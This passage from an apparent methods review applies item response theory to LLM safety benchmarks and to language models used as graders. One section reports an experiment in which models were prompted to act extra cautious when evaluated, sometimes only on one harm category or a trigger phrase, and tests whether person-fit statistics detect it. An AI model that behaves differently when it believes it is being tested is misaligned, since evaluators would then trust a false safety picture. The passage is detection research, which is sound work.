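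The first factor has better support. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its trait estimates correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with those for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A language model judge scored all three benchmarks, so a difference in scoring method can't easily explain the negative correlations. This supports the earlier findings, cited in *PowerBench*, that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

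This makes a raw safety total a bad matching variable. A model that refuses nearly everything gains points on HarmBench and loses them on OR-Bench-Hard, while a permissive model does the reverse, so the two can end up with the same total. A DIF test would then compare the strictest models with the most permissive ones as if they were equally safe. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the average correlation between the three benchmarks' traits from −0.18 to 0.78, and 25 prompts were enough to reproduce the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.96.

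### How stable the item parameters are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also split their models at random into halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept, on average, only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

Part of the loss comes from selecting the prompts with the highest values, which are high partly by chance. The estimated discrimination can also grow without limit. This occurs when every model above some trait level happens to refuse a prompt and every model below it complies, because a steeper curve then always fits better. It is more likely with few test-takers.

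Regularization reduces the problem by penalising extreme values. The researchers used a prior that makes very high discriminations unlikely, and the top prompts then kept 68% and 76%. This gain alone doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate, since a prior strong enough to make all the discriminations equal would produce 100%. But the researchers report that their prior left most values unchanged, so it seems to have corrected mainly the extremes.

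Large differences in discrimination can arise between random halves of one group, so a large gap between languages or developers is not enough on its own to show non-uniform DIF. The analyst should compare it with the gaps between random groups. Restricting the analysis to the Rasch model avoids the problem but assumes that all prompts discriminate equally. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model still had the better BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, on seven. Both results make sense if the discriminations really differ but about 170 models are too few to estimate most of them well.

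### Why some studies find one factor

Zhang and colleagues justified the single trait in their ten-language study by an eigenvalue ratio of 7.4, but a ratio that high is compatible with two traits. Suppose half the prompts depend on one trait and half on another, the two traits correlate at $r$, and there are many equally reliable prompts of each kind. The ratio is then approximately

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

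A correlation of 0.5 gives an eigenvalue ratio of 3, the study's threshold, and a correlation of 0.76 gives 7.4. The traits for direct and contextual requests on HarmBench, which correlated at 0.785, would give 8.3. An analyst using the ratio would therefore accept one factor for those prompts, but Stewart and colleagues compared predictions and found that two factors were better. The ratio shows whether one trait dominates, while held-out prediction can also detect smaller traits.

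The studies also differed in how varied their content was, and we should expect more traits when the content is more varied. MultiJail contains mostly harmful requests, so its prompts have more in common than those in a set that includes recitation of copyrighted text. The eight-benchmark study's content was more varied still, with harmless requests that look dangerous and questions on truthfulness.

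A study may also report a single trait because it never tried fitting more than one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a one-trait model to each of six safety benchmarks. The trait ranked the language models almost exactly as the raw safety scores did, with correlations of at least 0.97. This is useful for reproducing rankings with fewer prompts, which is the paper's purpose, but it is very weak evidence that only one trait exists. The trait estimate is close to a weighted count of safe responses, so it would track the raw score even if the benchmark mixed several traits. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, instead checks question by question which abilities capability benchmarks measure.

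A second trait won't create DIF if the groups have the same mix of traits at every total score. An analyst can therefore compare the groups on each suspected trait before relying on the total.

### Independent responses

IRT models assume local independence, which means that once we know a test-taker's trait, one response tells us nothing more about another. For two prompts,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \theta) = P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta)$$

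The assumption that a model's answers are related only through the trait fails if two prompts share something else, such as a template or an unusual subject. It also fails if a researcher asks all the questions in one conversation and an early refusal makes later ones more likely. Separate conversations solve the second problem but not the first. They also aren't possible in multi-step tasks, where, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, difficulty can depend on the model's own earlier actions.

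Yen's Q3, a common check of local independence, subtracts the fitted model's prediction from each response and correlates the remainders for each pair of items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies it to four capability benchmarks, adjusting for the average correlation. The share of pairs above the usual limit of 0.20 ranged from 0.2% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 2.1% for TruthfulQA. The study concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

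A small share of pairs can still involve many items. A test of 398 prompts has about 79,000 pairs, and one cluster of 40 related prompts, a tenth of the test, would account for 780 of them, or about 1%. The check also needs a large pool of models. With 81 models, about 4% of pairs would be above 0.20 by chance, so it would be hard to tell real dependence from noise in a study the size of the HarmBench analysis.

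Dependence between prompts makes a test look more precise than it is. Suppose ten prompts share an opening sentence that, in Thai, sounds like fiction. Models might comply with all ten more often, and an analyst would count ten flags although there was only one cause. Grouping similar prompts and testing each group as a unit would better show how widespread the problem was.

### Models that are nearly copies

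Test-takers should also be independent of one another, but language models often are not. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they have only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the study, this redundancy is harmless for item parameters but not for statistics that count models. Even for item parameters, it is harmless only if related models don't share tendencies specific to particular questions.

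The usual formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of the cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $m$ is the number in each family, and $\rho$ is the correlation between models in the same family. If 1,000 models came in 50 equal families and their residual responses to a question correlated at 0.2 within families, they would provide about as much information as 208 independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much as 95.

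*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, measures how similar models from the same family are in ability. Its 13 models come from four families, and differences between families accounted for 76% of the variance in ability, even when the statistical model did not include family. Assigning the models to families at random would give about 25%. For estimating an average over models, such as a typical ability, the 13 models therefore provide only about as much information as four or five independent ones.

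Models from the same family cause a problem for DIF tests when they share quirks on particular prompts. Their similar ability is harmless by itself, since the test compares models of equal ability anyway. Suppose 40 models come from five families of eight, and a new layout changes their logits of refusal on one prompt. The change is the same for every model in a family, but it varies between families with a standard deviation of 1 and averages zero over all the families that might exist. The standard error of the average change is then about $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$, but an analyst who treats the 40 models as independent will calculate about $1/\sqrt{40} = 0.16$. An average change of 0.45, which could easily arise by chance, will look nearly three standard errors from zero.

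Settings can inflate the number of test-takers in the same way. The ten-language study, for example, has 61 configurations of 16 models. In the HarmBench analysis, the 11 Anthropic test-takers include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries whose answers differed on 8.0% to 9.4% of prompts, slightly less than each entry's own answers changed in a repeat run. The two names probably refer to the same model.

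But agreement between models doesn't prove that they are related. Suppose two unrelated models both refuse 90% of the time on one half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. They will agree on 82% of prompts, and their responses will correlate at 0.64, because the same prompts tend to draw refusals from both. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows a similar effect in 72 models' answers to a benchmark of academic and professional questions. When its statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the remaining correlations between models shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

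If nearly every model in the pool comes from one developer, difficulty can also absorb a quirk they share, which will then look like a property of the prompt. DIF between developers is one form of this leftover correlation. If Anthropic's models all refuse a prompt more often than their caution predicts, they are correlated on that prompt, and the prompt has DIF. The correlation is a finding if the claim is about the Anthropic models that exist now, and a nuisance if the analyst wants to generalise to models at large.

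Botter discusses these difficulties in *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026), an article in a measurement journal that lists eight open problems. Stewart and colleagues, who include Botter, cite three of these problems to explain their choices. They did not use a model for graded scores, because each threshold between grades would rest on few responses from related models, and good predictions wouldn't show that the thresholds were right. They also did not fit separate item parameters for OpenAI and Anthropic, because nobody has established that anchor selection and standard errors work for groups as small and interrelated as 21 and 11 models. They add that their simpler tests are also subject to these problems.

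Simulations could address part of this. An analyst can generate artificial responses in which families share quirks of a known size but no prompt has a true group difference, then count how many prompts the method wrongly flags. The analyst would have to estimate the size of the quirks from real data, which is difficult with few families. Resampling whole families instead of single models gives more accurate standard errors for a prompt feature, but it needs more than four or five families to work well. It can't help with a comparison of two developers if each developer counts as one family.

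### When nearly every model passes

An item is saturated when almost all the test-takers give the same response. In three of the four HELM Safety datasets that Stewart and colleagues considered, almost every model passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. These datasets were saturated despite the age of the models, the newest of which came out in late 2025. Only HarmBench, at 67%, varied enough for them to analyse.

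If 38 of 77 models refuse a prompt, the standard error of its log-odds of refusal is about 0.23. If 76 refuse, the standard error is about 1.0, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the one model that didn't. Two independent groups of 77 models with refusal rates that high would have to differ by nearly 3 logits for a test to detect DIF. A saturated benchmark can therefore appear free of DIF because the test had almost no chance of finding it.

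Spagliardi and colleagues are more optimistic about what can be recovered. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores as close as 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by almost five units on the estimated trait.

Much of this extra resolution comes from the change of scale. Those scores correspond to 43 unsafe replies and 1 unsafe reply, and their logits are 3.1 and 6.9. Reporting the number of failures would show the difference without an IRT model. The estimates near the top are also less stable. One more unsafe reply would lower the logit by about 0.7 for the model at 0.999, but by only about 0.02 for the model at 0.957. A single mistake by the judge could noticeably change the position of one of the safest models.

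Adding weaker models restores some variation, and a dataset that is saturated for current models may still measure older ones well. But the difficulties would then describe how weak models respond, and applying those difficulties to strong models assumes invariance between the two groups. Harder prompts avoid that assumption but change the content. For example, adding jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get around a model's training, tests resistance to disguise as well as willingness to refuse. If the prompts have to stay the same, repeated runs can show how often each model fails, though very rare failures may require many thousands of runs.

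### When only one model matters

A company that has deployed one model usually wants to know how that model behaves, and patterns found by comparing different models may not hold within a single model. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

The trait estimate also depends on which models are in the pool. When software sets the average caution to 0, adding permissive models raises every other model's estimate. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* notes that a long enough test can measure a single respondent very precisely, but psychometric modelling generally needs several respondents.

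One can still estimate the item parameters from other models and then check whether the model of interest fits them. Person-fit statistics do this by measuring how probable a model's whole pattern of responses is:

$$\ell = \sum_i \big[x_i \ln P_i + (1 - x_i)\ln(1 - P_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the response to prompt $i$, and $P_i$ is the predicted probability that $x_i = 1$ at the model's estimated trait level. The analyst standardises $\ell$ and flags very low values. A model that refuses mild requests but complies with blatantly dangerous ones will get a low value even if its total score looks normal.

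Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models whose system prompt told them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every prompt, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to prompts with a trigger phrase. At a 10% false alarm rate, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of the runs where the instruction applied to every prompt.

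The general instruction raised estimated caution by a median of 1.69 on a scale where the standard deviation across models is about 1. Person-fit often missed this change for the same reason that DIF tests miss feature A, the invented feature that lowered refusals equally on all ten prompts. If all the responses shift together, the pattern looks normal for a more cautious model. Comparing each model with its own earlier estimate worked better, detecting 84% of these runs.

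The missed runs are also relevant to whether the trait exists. Under two of the three wordings, person-fit flagged only 4 of 21 general runs, so most models' refusals rose in roughly the pattern that one trait would predict. This result is closer than any correlation between models to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, because the experimenters changed something and many responses moved together. The evidence is limited because a model that refuses almost everything leaves little pattern to check, and because the test covered only HarmBench's direct requests.

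A researcher doesn't need a trait to find out whether a feature affects one model. With 100 runs of a borderline prompt in each version, the difference in refusal rates has a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. Averaging the changes in logits over many prompts gives a general effect for that model, and the deviations from the average show for which prompts the effect is unusual. The average and the deviations depend on the choice of prompts but not on which other models are available.

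## Language models as raters

When a language model grades texts, the texts are the test-takers and the model is part of the measuring instrument. As with human examiners, the marks can depend on the rater as well as the text. Two equally good essays get different marks if one goes to a strict examiner and the other to a lenient one. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* notes that this makes the marks a less reliable measure of ability. The usual remedy is a statistical model that estimates both each rater's severity and each text's quality.

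### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989, extends the ordinary Rasch model by subtracting a term for every further influence on the score:

$$\ln\frac{P_{njdk}}{P_{njd(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \eta_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

Here $P_{njdk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives text $n$ the grade $k$ on criterion $d$. The text's quality is $\theta_n$, the rater's severity is $\eta_j$, and $\delta_d$ is higher for criteria on which good grades are harder to get. The threshold $\tau_k$ sets how hard it is to move from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. All the terms are in logits.

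Suppose a judge with severity 0.5 grades a reply of quality 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, using a criterion with $\delta = 0$ and thresholds of −1 and 1. The log-odds are 1.5 for a 1 over a 0 and −0.5 for a 2 over a 1. Grades 0, 1 and 2 therefore have probabilities of 0.12, 0.55 and 0.33, and the average grade is 1.21. A judge with severity −0.5 would give the same reply an average grade of 1.57.

Severity can be estimated only if the raters grade some of the same texts. If one judge grades all the English replies and another grades all the Thai ones, a low average in Thai could mean a severe judge or weak replies. A crossed design, in which every judge grades every text, avoids this problem. Human examiners rarely have time for that, so their severity has to be estimated with a statistical model from the few texts they share. Language models can easily grade everything, and the differences between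 their average scores show their relative severity without a statistical model.

### Severe towards everyone, or only towards a dialect

Differential rater functioning (DRF) means that a rater's severity depends on a feature of the text. To test for it, the analyst replaces $\eta_j$ in the formula with

$$\eta_j + \gamma_g + \phi_{jg}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is an effect of feature $g$ that all raters share and $\phi_{jg}$ is the extra severity of rater $j$ towards texts with that feature. *autopsych*, a program for Rasch analysis, uses the same two kinds of term to test items for DIF, with the item in place of the rater.

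In an invented example, three judges decide whether forum posts are acceptable. Each post has a quality of 1 logit and two versions with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English.

| Judge | Severity, standard | Severity, dialect | Accepted, standard | Accepted, dialect | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
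| C | 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% | 62% |

B and C treat dialect posts identically, so a researcher who looked only at those posts couldn't tell the two judges apart. C's overall rates make it look slightly severe, but correcting for severity works only for B. Adding 1 logit to all of B's judgments brings them into line with A's. Adding 0.5 logits to all of C's would leave its judgments of dialect posts half a logit too low and push those of standard posts half a logit too high.

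If the posts did not come in matched pairs, the researcher could still compare the judges with each other, because they all saw the same posts. B is 1 logit more severe than A in both dialects, while C is as severe as A in one and 1 logit more severe in the other. But these comparisons don't show which judge is right. Software that assumes the $\phi_{jg}$ average to zero across judges would estimate that the dialect posts are a third of a logit worse, that C is two thirds of a logit too severe towards them, and that A and B are a third of a logit too lenient. If all three judges behaved like C, the software would find no DRF.

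*Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates such interactions for nine language models. It tests 90 combinations of model and item for differences from human raters and finds a significant interaction in 30. A 5% test would produce four or five by chance. It also tests whether each model's severity depends on question order and on the identity group that a text targets, and concludes that question order can meaningfully affect the ratings.

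### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the severity of 12 judge models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main data. The judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of school writing. Each judge scored each of its essays three times. The study cost about $460.

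ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with up to 200 points for each of five criteria. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points between the two models. Their correlations with the human scores were similar, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet, and every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, so a developer can't use correlation to tell how severe a judge is.

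The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and it is unclear how strict those graders were. This makes the zero point uncertain but doesn't affect the 219-point spread between judges. ASAP has a better human comparison, because two trained raters scored each essay. Their average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The standard deviation of the judges' averages was 8 to 15 times that of the human raters' averages, though two raters give only a rough estimate of how much people vary.

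Severity matters most when someone applies a cutoff. With a pass mark of 600 on ENEM, 56% of all essays would pass on the human scores but fail on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate and remove the judge's average offset. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

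The remaining errors arise because judges disagree about particular essays. Differences in severity accounted for 17% of the variance in scores, and disagreements specific to one judge and one essay accounted for another 14%. Variation between repeated runs accounted for only 8%, so averaging more runs can't help much. If a judge were severe only towards writers of a certain background, that bias would be part of the 14%. Neither dataset records the writers' backgrounds, so Sunkavalli could not test for such bias.

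The study also reports two failed predictions. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans, as measured by weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and random relabelling could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This is weak evidence that severity doesn't matter for choosing a judge, because all 12 judges had kappas between 0.18 and 0.38 and the test could detect only reversals larger than about half that range. The other failed prediction was that new model versions would change in severity without changing in kappa.

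Raters often let a general impression of an essay influence all their marks for it, which psychometricians call halo. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that language model judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When both groups scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli leaves open how the judges' halo compares with people's. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo of the six cheapest judges, which supports scoring the criteria of a harm rubric separately too.

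### New versions and new tasks

Human raters become stricter or more lenient over time, and psychometricians have extended the many-facet model to track this drift. A hosted language model can instead change abruptly when its provider replaces it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model is more lenient. Values in the ASAP column are averages over four sets of essays.

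| Change | Shift on ENEM, points of 1,000 | Correlation with humans on ENEM | Shift on ASAP, % of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | −2.0 |

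All five ENEM shifts were too large to be due to chance. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if the pupils wrote equally well. The correlation with human scores would rise slightly. Weighted kappa did change in four of the five cases, because it depends partly on severity, but it doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

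Having each new version score the same set of essays is a better check. With 20 essays, this would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would take about 100 essays. Providers can also withdraw a version. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so it has no ASAP scores.

A version's shift can depend on the task, as the last column of the table shows. Sonnet 4.6 was much more severe than 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on the English ones. Correcting the scores on one task with an offset estimated on the other would therefore make them worse.

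Sunkavalli tested for this kind of differential functioning by comparing each judge's severity, in standard deviations of the human scores, between ENEM and ASAP. The change ranged from −0.84 to +0.42, and the analysis flagged five of the 11 judges. But this doesn't show that the judges treat Portuguese and English differently, because the two collections also differ in genre, writers, human graders and marking scheme. When the judges gave the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, so the marking scheme alone can produce changes of about the same size, even with the same essays in the same language.

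In English, even the ranking of judges by severity depended on the wording of the instructions. After a paraphrase, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.56, compared with 0.89 in Portuguese.

Severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this is regression to the mean. Essays with very high human scores include some that the graders happened to overrate, and any other grader would tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on ASAP by sorting the essays by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but the pattern was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth. A researcher who finds that a judge is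 harsher on a group of strong writers should therefore check whether it is equally harsh on other strong writers.

### Prompt wordings as items

The wording of the grading instructions can also serve as the item. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven judges each grading prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model to each judge's scores:

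$$P(Y_{pn} \geq k) = \sigma\big(a_p(\theta_n - b_{pk})\big)$$

Here $Y_{pn}$ is the score of text $n$ under prompt version $p$. Each version has its own discrimination $a_p$ and thresholds $b_{pk}$, while the text's quality $\theta_n$ is the same for all four versions.

Choi and colleagues summarise the results with two statistics. The first measures how much the spread of estimated quality among texts given the same score varies between prompt versions, and they accept values below 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they accept values above 0.7. When GPT-4o graded the relevance of news summaries, its values were 0.05 and 0.92, and it passed both tests. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded images, its reliability was above 0.9, but its variation between prompts was at least 1.00 on every task. No judge passed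 on all criteria.

The first statistic cannot detect a uniform shift in scores. If typing errors in the prompt make a judge give every text one point less, and no text was already at the bottom of the scale, texts that used to share a score still share one. The spread within each score is therefore unchanged, and the statistic indicates perfect consistency. The shift would appear in the thresholds $b_{pk}$.

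High reliability doesn't show that a judge is right. The model estimates a text's quality from the same judge's four scores, so it counts anything that raises all four as quality. A judge that always prefers longer texts would look highly reliable. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not capture biases towards length, position or a judge's own outputs, and suggest adding DIF tests in future work. This would only partly solve the problem. Testing whether the four prompts work the same way for short and long texts could show that one wording makes the length bias worse. But if the bias is equal under all four, the prompts will show no DIF, and the researcher will need outside evidence to detect that the long texts are overrated.

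### Agreement on quality but not on hard cases

Two groups of raters can agree on which texts are good but differ on which are hard to rate consistently. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 summaries of news articles, which eight people and 17 small open-weight language models had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the human and language model ratings, then averaged the absolute differences between actual and predicted ratings over the raters in each group. They call this average "residual hardness". It is high when the raters' scores for a summary remain erratic after the Rasch model accounts for the summary's quality, the raters' severity and the criterion.

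The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at 0.145. The contrast was clearer when the three expert human raters were compared with the seven largest models, with rank correlations of 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. Consistency was harder for the models, with 75% of cases above their median hardness, compared with 51% for people. Coherence was harder for people, at 57% compared with 35% for the models.

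These results don't prove that models and people find different texts confusing. An average of three experts' residuals is noisy, and noise would weaken the correlation even if models and people found the same texts confusing. The fitted model also gives each rater a single severity for all four criteria. If some judges are strict only about consistency, which is a form of DRF, their consistency ratings will be far from the predictions even if no summary is hard to judge. Adding an interaction between rater and criterion would show how much of the difference remains.

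A good overall correlation doesn't guarantee that a judge is dependable on individual cases. Cong and colleagues used simple features of the article and the summary, such as length and the number of digits, to partly predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for models. Their classifier ranked a random case of this kind above a random other case 63% of the time. That is enough to prioritise some cases for human review, but far from enough to find all the cases of this kind.

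### Native language, padding and spelling

Researchers in educational testing applied DIF methods to automated scores before large language models were commonly used as graders. In *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, an early language model, to imitate human raters and compared its scores with human scores. Both sets of scores were for spoken answers from 15,000 pupils learning English in American schools. Kwako and colleagues matched pupils on their reading, writing and listening scores, but not on the speaking scores being tested. They then compared native speakers of nine other languages or language groups with native speakers of Spanish.

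In the oldest age group, the matched pupils' human scores differed by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, which counts as moderate DIF. The difference was 0.025 larger in BERT's scores, a statistically significant but very small increase, so BERT mostly reproduced a difference already in the human scores. BERT was given only transcripts, so it couldn't have reacted to accents. The difference might not be bias, since pupils who read and write equally well may really differ in how well they speak.

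Newer studies have mostly changed the texts and measured the effect on scores, as in other perturbation studies of judges. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scoring system in which GPT-5 models extract features from a short answer and a regression combines them into a score from 1 to 5. The answers describe how a student would handle a situation such as a dispute between colleagues, so writing style is not supposed to affect the score. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, altered 545 answers in several ways. The effects below are in standard deviations.

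| Change to the answer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Repeating the whole answer | −0.24 |
| Adding a sentence that names the skill being tested | −0.01 |
| Adding a summary of the scenario | 0.01 |
| Adding a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40% of characters | −0.70 |
| Rewriting at the reading level of an American third-grader | −0.19 |
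| Rewriting at the reading level of a first-year university student | 0.10 |
| Swapping in an answer to a question about a different skill | −1.33 |

The system resisted padding well, whereas older systems had rewarded repeated text. But its average score rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the most complex, even though Walsh and Ivan conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure have very little or no effect. Some of this increase may be legitimate, because the simplest version was about 12 words shorter than the original and may have lost content.

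These averages also don't show whether a change affects all answers equally. The stock phrase raised the average from 3.11 to 3.28 and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests it helped weak answers most. A breakdown by original score would test this.

Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, did break their results down this way. They told GPT-4o to ignore language errors and had it score 5,875 of the ASAP essays for content, before and after adding spelling errors or Spanish words and phrases. Because each essay is compared with an altered version of itself, real differences between bilingual and monolingual pupils (impact) are not mistaken for bias.

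In the weakest quarter of essays, the versions with Spanish often scored higher than the originals. Unaltered essays in that quarter also scored higher when GPT-4o graded them again, because some of the lowest first scores were unlucky. The Spanish versions scored slightly lower than these regraded essays, so the increase doesn't show a bonus for bilingual writing. Meng and colleagues could detect this only because they had also rescored the unaltered essays. The alterations also made scores less consistent. After some words were replaced with similar Spanish ones, one weak essay rose from 0.15 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another dropped from 0.45 to 0. These are extreme cases, but each pupil gets only one score and doesn't benefit if errors cancel out across a school.

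### When DIF in a tested model belongs to the judge

When a judge model grades the replies in a safety benchmark, the tested model, the prompt and the judge all affect the score, so an error by the judge can look like DIF in the tested model. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 20% of prompts in both English and Thai. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies in each language, but catches 90% of the unsafe ones in English and only 60% in Thai. The measured unsafe rate will be 22% in English and 16% in Thai, so the model will seem safer in Thai although its behaviour is the same. If the judge misses unsafe replies only on prompts that use Thai slang, those prompts will appear to have DIF.

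Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, include all three influences in one model, with the tested model as test-taker, the prompt as item and the judge as rater. They estimated from GPT-4's verdicts in the MT-Bench benchmark that GPT-4 favoured models from its own company, OpenAI, by 0.41 logits, which multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.5. They call this a violation of measurement invariance. But verdicts from GPT-4 alone can't distinguish favouritism from a real advantage of OpenAI's models, because both would raise the same models' win rates by the same amount. How much of the effect is attributed to each therefore depends on how the fitting procedure penalises large estimates. Verdicts on the same replies by judges from other companies would provide the missing comparison.

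A more informative design holds the reply fixed and changes only what else the judge sees. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) used this design to study groups of models that discuss a question. A model answered alone, then again after seeing six peers' opinions. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, the estimated rate at which the model endorsed that answer rose from 14% to 33% on a benchmark about common misconceptions. Judges then rated each revised answer twice, once with the peers' opinions hidden and once with them visible.

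The opinions also affected most of the judges, but not all in the same direction. When shown the opinions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings if the peers were right and lower ratings if they were wrong. Four other judges did the reverse, and a sixth showed almost no effect. A study that used one judge and always showed it the opinions could not have separated the change in the answers from that judge's reaction.

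The same design works for safety. Suppose that requests in a dialect seem to get more unsafe replies. The researcher collects a reply to the plain version and to the dialect version of each request, then shows the judge each reply next to each version. Invented results for the share of replies labelled unsafe might be:

| | Judge sees the plain request | Judge sees the dialect request |
|---|---|---|
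| Reply to the plain request | 20% | 30% |
| Reply to the dialect request | 22% | 33% |

An ordinary benchmark measures only the top left and bottom right cells, and would show that dialect raises the unsafe rate by 13 points. The replies account for only 2 or 3 of those points, which is the difference between the cells in either column, where the judge sees the same request. The judge accounts for 10 or 11, which is the difference between the cells in either row, where the reply is the same.

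In terms of the many-facet model, the log-odds that judge $j$ labels model $m$'s reply to prompt $i$ as safe are

$$\theta_m - \beta_i - \eta_j - \tau_{ig} - \phi_{ijh}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the prompt's hardness, $g$ is the version of the request that the model answered and $h$ is the version that the judge sees. DIF in the tested models' behaviour is $\tau_{ig}$, and the judge's own reaction to the feature is $\phi_{ijh}$. In an ordinary benchmark $g$ and $h$ are always the same, so one judge's labels reveal only the sum of the two. Varying $g$ and $h$ separately makes it possible to estimate each.

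This works only if the feature is in the request and does not show in the reply. A reply to a Thai request is usually in Thai too, so the judge still has difficulty reading it, whichever request it sees. The researcher can have the same judge grade a careful translation, but then has to check that the translation is as harmful as the original.

Using several judges also helps. If the tested models really behave differently on a prompt, all competent judges should find the difference, whereas one judge's error should not appear in the others' labels. But agreement between judges can't rule out an error they share. The regrading in the ten-language refusal study had the same limitation.

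Replies whose status is already known can reveal even a shared error. The researcher prepares replies that speakers of the language have classified as safe or unsafe, and measures how often the judge gets them right in each version. In the Thai example, the true unsafe rate follows from the measured rate, the false alarm rate and the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches:

$$\frac{0.16 - 0.05}{0.60 - 0.05} = 0.20$$

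The known replies have to resemble those the tested models write, because a judge that recognises blatant harm may still miss subtle harm. Guerra and colleagues made a similar check with answers known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, the judges rated right answers an average of 1.6 points higher than wrong ones, and 3.3 points higher when they could see the correct answer. The statistical model fitted without any warning signs, even though the judges distinguished the answers poorly when they couldn't see the correct one.

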